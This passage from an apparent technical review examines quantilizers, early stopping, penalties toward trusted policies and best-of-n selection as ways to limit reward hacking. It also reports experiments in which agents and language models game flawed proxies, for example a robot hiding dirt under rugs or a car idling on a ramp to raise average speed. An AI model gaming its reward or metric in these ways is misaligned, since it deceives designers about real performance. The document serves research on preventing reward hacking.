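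These results don't follow the theory closely. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, because the hidden effect there can only be a penalty. Yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. One likely reason is that forward lean correlated with good performance among the human demonstrations, so selecting by lean picked out better players. The correlation failed only at the extreme lean that the maximiser found.

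The quantilizers may also have performed worse because their training samples were small. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network that learns from four games will probably make mistakes that none of the players made. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, while a trained network only approximates one. In Video Pinball, stricter selection didn't even reliably raise the proxy score.

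In these experiments, most of the advantage over maximising came from staying close to what people do, and selecting among their actions usually added little. The results still count against step 2, because the systems with lower scores served the designer better. The results are weaker evidence that a quantilizer can do much more than the people it learns from.

### Where the trusted behaviour comes from

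The guarantee depends on a base distribution whose actions do little hidden harm on average. MIRI acknowledged this when it announced Taylor's design. A decade later, *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different way to prevent reward hacking, still describes the right distribution and fraction as hard to set.

Treating all actions as equally likely is easiest but can work badly. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to an accurate reward and many others lead to the same faulty state. A quantilizer that chooses at random among actions will nearly always end up in the faulty state, while one that chooses among states has an even chance of avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base distribution alongside maximisers. If most of the possible plans that score well involve gathering resources,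 choosing among them at random gives no protection, even though human pickers seldom use such plans.

Human behaviour has to be recorded, though, and harmful actions may be too rare to appear in the record. If 30,000 demonstrations contain no disaster, the designer can be 95% confident that the demonstrators cause one less than once in 10,000 tries. A 0.01-quantilizer might still cause one as often as once in 100 tries. With 3,835 demonstrations without a disaster, the number Carey had for Hopper, the same reasoning gives a limit of about one in 1,280 for the demonstrators and one in 128 for a 0.1-quantilizer.

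Developers can get unlimited samples by training a model to imitate people and using the model as the base distribution. The guarantee is then relative to the model's behaviour, which may include strange actions that no person would take. If the model produces a harmful action once in 1,000 tries, and that action scores highly on the metric, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it once in 10 tries.

The limit also applies to good actions. If people find a brilliant plan once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000. This weakness can't be removed without weakening the guarantee, because the proof applies equally to brilliant and disastrous plans. A quantilizer suits tasks that a person could do well enough on their best day. For a task that no person has come close to solving, a single choice from the top 1% of human behaviour will almost certainly fail.

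### How the cost grows with the score

Even with a good base distribution, the right fraction q depends on how quickly hidden harm rises among the high-scoring actions, which can't be determined from the average. For example, two groups of demonstrators could have the same scores as before and the same average hidden harm of 0.02. In the first group, the top 20% of actions each have a harm of 0.1. In the second, the top 2% each have a harm of 1. All other actions are harmless.

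| System | True value, first group | True value, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| q = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| q = 0.01 | 0.88 | −0.02 |

Lowering the fraction from 0.1 to 0.01 helps with the first group but is a serious mistake with the second. A designer who knows only the average can't tell which group the system is learning from. If the fraction is too large, most of the choices are mediocre. And if every gain in score brings a larger hidden harm, no fraction below 1 helps, because the metric is bad.

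One alternative is to choose among all actions that score within, say, 10% of the best one. This avoids mediocre choices, but in the orchard the only plan within 10% of 400 apples is to strip the neighbour's trees. The method works better if the designer caps the score at a level that some safe plan is known to reach. With a cap of 150 apples, bringing the ladders and stripping the neighbour's trees both get the maximum score. If the robot then chooses between them in proportion to how often human pickers use each, it brings the ladders 119 times for every time it strips the trees.

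### Many steps in a row

The guarantee covers a single choice, but most tasks require many. Suppose that raiding the neighbour's orchard takes ten steps, such as opening the gate and moving the ladders, and that a human picker takes each next step one time in ten. A picker then completes the raid once in ten billion tries. If each step raises the expected harvest, a robot that quantilizes every step with q = 0.1 completes the raid every time, because quantilizing makes each step ten times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

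The robot could instead quantilize once, over complete plans. The factor of ten then applies to the whole task, and the raid happens at most once in a billion tries. Carey's experiments also rank whole episodes, but the trained networks then choose their actions step by step.

Choosing once for a whole season, instead of every day, gives up most of the possible score. Suppose a season has 100 days, and the harvest on each day varies independently along a bell curve. The top 10% of days average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a robot that quantilizes every day gains 175 daily standard deviations. Good and bad days tend to cancel out, so the standard deviation of a season's total is only ten times that of a single day, and a robot that picks from the top 10% of whole seasons gains only 17.5 daily standard deviations.

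Whether the designer has to accept this loss depends on how the hidden harm arises. If each day's harm depends only on that day's action, quantilizing every day is fine, because the expected harm is at most ten times that of the pickers on each day, and therefore over the whole season. The danger comes from harms that build up over several steps, like the raid.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has worked on a version for tasks in which one choice affects the next. Each situation, rather than each action, carries a penalty that the designer does not know. The designer assumes only that a trusted policy incurs a limited penalty on average. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it has the highest guaranteed reward after subtracting the worst penalty consistent with that assumption. In the worst case, the whole penalty comes from the situation whose frequency has increased most compared with the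 trusted policy, so a quantilal policy keeps that increase small unless the extra reward is worth it.

This prevents the compounding in the orchard. Human pickers reach the situation "the neighbour's trees are bare" once in ten billion tries. A policy that reached it every time would make it ten billion times as common, and the possible penalty would outweigh any gain in apples. Individual steps towards the raid can become more common, as long as the raid itself stays rare.

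Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that a computer can find a quantilal policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy assumes that later rewards count for less by a constant factor at each step. Finding the best ordinary policy for such a task also takes polynomial time, so quantilising is not fundamentally harder than maximising.

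As with the aspiration-based agents, the result requires a complete model of the task, with every situation listed and the right probabilities. The list must also record whatever might be harmful. If the model records only the number of apples in the basket, it doesn't distinguish a basket from the neighbour's orchard from one filled from the farmer's own trees, so nothing in the model makes a quantilal policy avoid the raid.

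## Stopping early and staying close to a trusted policy

Quantilizers limit optimisation when they choose an action. Designers can also limit it during training. Reinforcement learning in games and simulators is a good place to test this, because experimenters can define a true reward, hide it from the agent and measure it afterwards.

The agent begins with a policy that acts almost at random or imitates someone else. It receives a reward after each step, and an algorithm adjusts its neural network to make actions that brought more reward than expected more likely. Over thousands of adjustments, the agent earns more reward. A designer who wants less optimisation pressure can stop training sooner, use a smaller network, or subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent strays from a policy that people already trust.

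### Larger networks, worse policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on a traffic simulator, a simulated Covid-19 epidemic, a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

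With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and with four of those it fell suddenly. In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 20 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed is 27.6. If it stays on the ramp, its commute never ends, but the average speed is 28.6.

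Some of the other failures are less clear-cut. In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also counted the political damage from restrictions that people see no reason for. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so the policies that scored worse on the true reward were safer and more expensive.

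Larger networks did no harm with the other four proxies. One of these proxies rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks mostly flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the ordinary game.

In Riverraid, with a proxy reward that put too little weight on smooth movement, both the proxy and true rewards rose early in training, and then the true reward fell, so stopping early would have helped. But the proxy score is not always a good gauge of over-optimisation. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over its acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward dropped.

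They also checked whether their proxies were simply bad by running an agent 30 times and correlating the proxy reward with the true reward across the runs. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, including some where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. One likely explanation is that runs of a single policy differ mainly by luck. A mild outbreak raises both rewards whatever the policy is, so the correlation is weak evidence of what happens when the policy changes.

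### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn with geometry. They study Markov decision processes, tasks where the result of an action depends only on the current situation and the action. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that situation.

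The frequencies that policies can achieve form a solid with flat sides. Training on a proxy moves the policy through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When the policy reaches a side, it turns and moves along that side in a direction that still raises the proxy. The true reward increases fastest in a somewhat different direction from the proxy. If these two directions of fastest increase are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises until the policy first reaches a side, but it may fall after a turn.

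Suppose the orchard robot divides its time between picking, pruning and idling. The metric gives 4 points for an hour of picking, 2 for pruning and 0 for idling. The farmer also cares about future harvests, so the true values are 2, 4 and 0.

| Stage | Picking | Pruning | Idling | Proxy per hour | True value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
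| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The robot can raise its proxy score fastest by spending idle time picking, which the farmer also likes. Once no idle time is left, it can raise the score only by giving up pruning, and the true value falls back to where it started.

### A rule for when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues measure how wrong a proxy is by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward. At 0 degrees, the proxy and the true reward rank every policy the same way. In the orchard, the angle is 60 degrees.

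Their stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on this angle. The designer tracks how much the proxy rises per unit of change in the occupancy measure, and stops when this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum, which is the rate when the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. If the policy moves at an angle φ to that direction, the rate is cos φ times the maximum. The true reward's direction could be up to θ further from the policy's, so the true reward might fall once φ and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ.

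In the orchard example, the proxy rises half as fast on the second stretch as on the first. When θ is 60 degrees, the threshold is 87% of the maximum rate, so the rule stops the robot when its idle time runs out, at a true value of 2.67. A designer who wrongly believes the angle is at most 20 degrees gets a threshold of 34%, trains the robot to the end and loses the gain.

If θ really is an upper limit, the true reward can't fall during training. When the proxy's rate of increase only declines, as it does if training always takes the steepest route, the rule also picks the point on the route with the highest worst-case true reward. The drawback is that the rule stops training as soon as *any* true reward within the angle might fall. A farmer who cares only about the metric would get 3.33 by stopping there, instead of 4.

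Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, cliff walks, decision trees and randomly generated tasks, with proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it also gave up true reward, on average from about 10% in the random tasks to 44% in the cliff walks. The median loss in the random tasks was about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss there.

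Even when there was a fall to prevent, stopping early often lost more than it saved. A line fitted to those runs suggests that the rule helped on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best possible policies, though the fit is loose. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. The 19.3% isn't an estimate for real systems, because the tasks were small and their rewards were drawn at random.

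### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who has a trusted policy can keep the optimised policy close to it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that people choose a proxy because it tracks their goal when behaviour is familiar. For example, average speed is a good measure of traffic as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require a proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the trusted policy gets.

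They then prove a lower limit on the improvement over the trusted policy:

true gain ≥ (1 / r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the trusted policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the occupancy measure has moved, and it penalises large increases in rare situations and actions far more heavily than KL divergence does.

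The formula applies to a quantilizer that makes a single choice. If it keeps the top fraction q, its χ² divergence from the trusted policy is 1/q − 1. The table assumes that proxy scores under the trusted policy follow a bell curve.

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 30% | 1.16 | 2.3 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
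| 10% | 1.75 | 9 | −0.06 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 99 | −4.1 | −0.46 |

A designer who wants a guarantee should keep about the top 30% when the correlation is 0.8, and about the top 10% when it is 0.95. These figures assume the worst case, and the actual gain may be much larger. Taylor's guarantee for quantilizers required that hidden effects never be good, but this one allows them to be good or bad, because the correlation limits how large they can be across the trusted policy's behaviour.

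#### Why situations matter more than actions

The usual penalty compares the agent's actions with those the trusted policy would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which also reflects the situations the agent gets into. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, but they can differ greatly in longer tasks.

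The diabetes simulator shows why. The agent sets the insulin dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If it gives slightly less than the trusted policy each time, its actions look almost normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Small changes add up in the same way when a quantilizer that chooses step by step ends up raiding the neighbour's orchard. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on actions alone, there is a task in which a policy improves the penalised score but earns less true reward than the trusted policy.

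Pan and colleagues had run into a similar problem when they tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. They tested three detectors on five tasks and measured how often each rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, although the best results were close to 90%.

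Situations are harder to compare than actions because a large simulator has too many situations to list. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to predict whether a situation came from the agent or from the trusted policy. The penalty increases with the network's estimated probability that the situation came from the agent.

#### What the penalty achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on three of Pan and colleagues' environments and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The tomato robot's proxy has a flaw like the shower in Everitt and colleagues' example, because every plant appears watered when the robot stands in a sprinkler. In the diabetes task, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the earlier roles, so the patient's health is the true reward and the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher (less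 negative) is better.

| Task | No penalty | Trusted policy alone | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes | −599,000 | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Full optimisation of the proxy did worst on every task, which is strong evidence against step 2 of the argument for weakness. In three of the four tasks, most of the improvement over full optimisation came from the trusted policy, much as in Carey's experiments with quantilizers. But here limited optimisation also improved substantially on the trusted policy. The penalty on occupancy closed about 85% of the gap between the trusted policy and an agent trained on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes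 tasks, and about 20% in the epidemic task.

The trusted policies were good starting points. One imitated a standard model of human driving, another a tuned insulin controller, and a third a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies. The tomato robot's trusted policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random a tenth of the time.

The table also overstates how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength for each. Their theorem suggests setting the strength to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), a rule that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates and builds on. A designer who used the χ² penalty on situations and actions together, with its strength set to a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, would have matched or beaten the trusted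 policy in all four tasks.

But the margin for error was narrow. In traffic, at least one of the five runs went badly wrong at half that strength, and at a quarter of it the median reward was −54,000, almost as bad as with no penalty. Too strong a penalty could also hurt. At five times that strength, the diabetes agent scored −113,000, well below the trusted policy. An exact penalty should have kept the agent close to that policy, so the approximations used in training probably caused the low score.

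### When the cheat and the honest policy score the same

A cleaning robot can get the same score by hiding dirt as by removing it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with a bin and four dirty squares. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the squares that don't look dirty, up to 24. The true reward is the number of loads that reach the bin.

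Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The cheating policy, which covers all the dirt, scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The honest policy scored 23.9 and 3.6.

No threshold on the proxy reliably selects the honest policy. A satisficer that needs 20, 22 or 24 clean-looking squares can get them by covering dirt with rugs. Aiming for exactly 23.9 doesn't help either, since a robot using rugs can leave a square uncovered now and then. If a quantilizer's base distribution contained the honest and cheating policies equally often, stricter selection would favour the cheating one, because it always gets the top score.

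Early stopping fails here too. When Osei trained an agent on the sensor's score for 500 episodes, the true reward stayed near zero throughout, so stopping sooner would not have helped. The final policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The agent can cover dirt with a single action, but delivering it takes a long series of moves that earn nothing extra.

Osei then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt and for still carrying a load at the end of an episode. Half of each batch of training data came from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. The resulting agent also scored 23 on the proxy, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. The demonstrations seem to have been essential, because in an earlier version newer data overwrote them and the true reward fell back towards zero.

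The paper describes this final policy as free of both kinds of cheating, but its totals include one penalised event. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still holding a load. The comparison uses only one layout, and Osei doesn't claim the result holds for others.

The penalised agent isn't a limited optimiser. Osei proves that in this grid, the rise in the sensor's count always equals the number of deliveries plus penalised events, so a robot that maximised the count minus one point per event would be maximising deliveries. The penalty corrected the metric, which was possible because Osei knew every way to cheat. If the robot could also have unplugged the sensor, the equation would no longer hold.

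Staying close to an honest policy might work without such a list. If the honest policy never covers dirt, any policy that sometimes does has an infinite χ² divergence from it. The designer would still need an honest policy to start from.

### What a designer has to know before stopping

Stopping early helps if the true reward rises first and falls later, but the proxy's curve doesn't show whether this will happen. In the orchard, the metric climbs from 2 to 3.33 to 4 both for the farmer who wants pruned trees and for one who wants only what the metric counts. A rule based only on this curve stops at the same point for both farmers, which is wrong for one of them. A better rule needs information about the proxy's error.

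Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires an estimate of the largest possible angle between the two rewards. If the estimate is too high, the rule only stops sooner than necessary, but if it is too low, the rule may give no protection. The angle is hard to estimate because it depends on the reward for every action in every situation, including many that nobody has seen.

The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use is easier to estimate. The designer can run the trusted policy, ask people to judge a sample of what happens, and compare their judgements with the proxy. But as with records of human demonstrations, the sample may contain none of the rare disasters. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in ordinary situations, but one situation in 10,000 brings a loss of 1,000 standard deviations that the proxy does not reflect. The correlation over all situations is then about 0.08, and a designer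 whose sample contained no disasters would apply far too weak a penalty.

If people can sometimes measure the true reward directly, they can keep correcting the proxy instead of settling on one stopping point. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that trains until their stopping rule is met, gets a more accurate proxy, and then continues. They prove that it ends at the best policy if the proxies keep getting closer to the true reward. A simpler version would measure the true reward at regular intervals and go back to the last good policy when that reward falls. Pan and colleagues found that the true reward can drop suddenly, which is a reason to keep those intervals short. The proxy also rose sharply at those drops, so an unexpected jump in the proxy is a good time for an extra check.

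## What language models show about limited optimisation

Language models are a good test of whether a lower score means worse results, because developers routinely optimise them for scores they know to be imperfect measures of quality. The score usually comes from a reward model, which is trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer.

Developers raise this score either by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, or by best-of-n, which only selects the highest-scoring of n answers. Both methods shift the distribution of answers away from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original distribution equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. In reinforcement learning, the divergence grows as training continues, though a KL penalty slows the growth.

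### The rise and fall measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true objective changes as a model is optimised harder against a proxy. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series against each proxy and also recorded the gold score.

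The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fit the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how much the proxy helps and β reflects how strongly its errors lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit the results of a new test with up to 60,000.

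In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value. Suppose a proxy works best with 100 answers.

| Answers compared | KL divergence | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 56% |

On this curve, moderate selection does best, but a designer can miss the best number of answers by a factor of ten in either direction without losing much. Comparing ten answers gives up 14% of the possible gain, and comparing 10,000 gives up 26%. The whole gain would disappear only at about five million answers. Reinforcement learning leaves less room for error, because without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

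In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Using larger proxy reward models or training them on more data raised the peak gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

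Developers can also improve the proxy during training by collecting fresh judgements and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round, but did not test this.

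A designer can respond to overoptimisation either by optimising less or by estimating the true objective better. Optimising less can at best reach the peak performance possible with the current estimate, whereas a better estimate raises that peak. Most later remedies do one or the other, and they support limited optimisation only to the extent that they work by optimising less.

The gold judge is the main weakness of these experiments. It is a model trained on human choices, and people sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. The proxies have the same architecture and were trained on its labels, so they may make similar errors. If so, the gold score would not reveal the shared errors, and the real decline could be larger than measured. Gao and colleagues also point out that their models were too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and that the curves may not hold for models that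 can.

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits at least one other kind of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the curve fitted the rise and fall in their quality with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length, which often inflates scores, did not remove the decline.

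### When comparing more answers hurts

Whether the true value of best-of-n answers peaks and then falls as n grows depends on the answers with the highest proxy scores. Suppose we rank a model's possible answers by proxy score, and each answer's true value equals its rank, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% are worthless tricks. A single random answer has an average value of 0.49. Choosing the highest-scoring answer raises the average to a peak of 0.81 with nine or ten samples. From about 70 samples on, this does worse on average than picking at random. The average is 0.36 with 100 samples, and with 1,000 the chosen answer is almost always a trick.

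This reward model ranks 99% of answers perfectly, so it would look excellent in an ordinary test. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the usual ways of grading reward models, which average over all answers. But when best-of-n compares 64 answers, nearly half of its choices come from the top 1%.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, for any true reward function. This is too general. Suppose answers are right if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and wrong otherwise. The highest-ranked answer is then right 40% of the time with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the true reward changes direction twice.

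A narrower result by Gui and colleagues avoids this problem. They prove that the best-of-n curve changes direction no more often than the curve of average true value against proxy rank. If true value rises with rank up to some point and then falls all the way to the top, the best-of-n curve must peak once and then fall, though the peak may be at n = 1. If true value never falls as rank increases, comparing more answers never hurts on average. Khalaf and colleagues call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but reward hacking is inevitable only for reward models that misrank answers near the top.

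Gui and colleagues also examine why the highest-scoring answers can be bad. Heavy-tailed scoring errors can cause this, as Kwa and colleagues proved, and so can bell-curve errors if the scores of bad answers are noisier. Suppose good answers are worth 1 and bad ones −1, both are equally common, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. Among answers that score 6, bad ones outnumber good ones by almost 300 to one. With enough answers to choose from, best-of-n does worse than picking at random.

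#### How often this happens with real reward models

Gui and colleagues studied how common such failures are, using public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The prompts covered maths, science, general knowledge, following instructions and programming. A program can check each answer, so no reward model is needed to stand in for human judgement. They tested 13 reward models on each of the five tasks, for a total of 65 combinations.

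In six combinations, all in programming, the answers in the top eighth by score were right less often than the average answer. One reward model worked best when selecting from two answers, and with 32 the share of correct programs had fallen by 6 percentage points. Three others lowered the share even when selecting from two answers, and with 32 it had fallen by between 8 and 17 points. One of those three has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model isn't necessarily safe.

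The remedy was to compare fewer answers. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to find reward models with a bad top eighth and to choose a limit on the number of answers compared, then tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 answers, the limit added about 9 points in the six bad combinations but less than 1 point on average over all 65. The whole gain came from optimising less, but a designer needs checked answers to know where to do so. The ordinary measure of how well a reward model ranks answers identified the risky cases about as well as the new one, so the standard tests were less misleading than one would expect from the argument about the top 1%.

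These results count against the view that best-of-n usually does harm. But 32 answers are too few to reveal rare faults. If only one answer in 10,000 is a high-scoring trick, it can affect at most 0.3% of choices among 32 answers, but nearly two thirds of choices among 10,000. Gui and colleagues separately tested four reward models on two sets of maths problems, with 256 answers per problem, and found no clear decline as long as the reward models were given both the question and the answer.

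### Finding the right amount of selection

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, looks for the peak directly. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and finds the n at which a small increase in n would neither raise nor lower the average true reward. For best-of-n, it solves this equation, where u is an answer's percentile by proxy score, written as a number from 0 to 1, and r(u) its true reward:

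∫ r(u) × (1 + n × log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The term in brackets is negative for low percentiles and positive for high ones. At n = 10 it changes sign at about the 90th percentile, because adding an eleventh answer makes the system more likely to choose an answer above that point and less likely to choose one below it. Increasing n improves the expected result as long as the answers above that point are better on average, as weighted by the formula. If the curve has more than one turn, the same equation also holds at a trough, so a designer should check the solution against neighbouring values.

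The designer can also make the choice less strict instead of reducing n. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher odds for higher scores. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. With the right setting, soft best-of-n then gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when n was about 50 or more.

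They also trained small proxies on preferences from a larger reward model, which again stood in for people. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as selection got stronger, and a well-chosen setting avoided the fall. Other proxies did not match the true reward from the start, so the best setting was not to select at all. All of these gains come from optimising less, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. HedgeTune needs measurements of the true objective, but uses them only to decide how hard to select.

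#### Limiting how much more likely an answer can become

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) aim for a method that stays safe however many answers it draws. Their analysis starts from two quantities. One is the reward model's average squared error, ε², on answers the base model typically writes. The other is coverage, C, which is large when the base model rarely writes the desired answers. If the ideal policy picks evenly from the best 1% of the base model's answers, C is 100.

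Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every method falls short of the ideal policy by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²). With a coverage C of 100 and a typical error ε of 0.02, that is 0.05, and no amount of computation removes it. Best-of-n can do much worse. The bound on its shortfall has one term that shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to turn up, and another that grows with √n, because an answer the reward model badly misjudges is also more likely to turn up. Even with the best n, halving the reward model's error reduces this bound by only 37%, compared with 50% for an ideal method. Best-of-n matches the ideal method only if no answer is much rarer under the base model than under the ideal policy.

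Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, works in three steps.

1. It draws n answers from the base model and scores them.
2. It calculates a cut-off from these scores. An answer below the cut-off gets a weight of zero, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score. The weights must average 1, and a setting called β determines how steeply they rise.
3. It draws fresh answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one. If it accepts none of the n, it returns one more random answer.

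Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.02. The cut-off is then 0.8, and the weight rises from 0 at the cut-off to 10 at a score of 1. The chosen answer scores 0.93 on average. Drawing more answers makes the method follow these weights more accurately but does not make the selection stricter. No answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the base model, which is the kind of limit a quantilizer has.

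The method improves results by optimising less, without new information about the true objective. When Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, accuracy levelled off as the number of answers grew, whereas with best-of-n it rose and then fell. The designer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on the reward model's error and on coverage, which are usually unknown. If β is set too cautiously, the method loses useful selection, just as best-of-n does when n is too small.

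### Correcting the score

Block later worked on a method that still picks the highest-scoring answer but changes how answers are scored. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) say in *From Curiosity to Caution* that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative in practice and rarely beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. It limits all unusual answers in the same way, including unusually good ones.

A method called caution is meant to detect answers that the reward model can't judge reliably. It uses a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal signals on answers that the language model typically writes. The predictions are accurate for familiar answers but poor for unusual ones, so caution subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score and picks the answer with the highest corrected score. Training the small network requires prompts and generated answers, but no labels.

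Yu and colleagues tested caution with a small open language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and compared up to 512 answers per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
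|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K with 512 answers, caution scores 9.6 points higher than the ordinary reward model. Stopping at the best n with the ordinary model would recover 7.8 of those points. The remaining 1.8 must come from a better estimate of which answers are right, since the ordinary model doesn't reach caution's 81.1% at any n. Caution's own accuracy peaks slightly above its result at 512, so it reduces overoptimisation but doesn't remove it.

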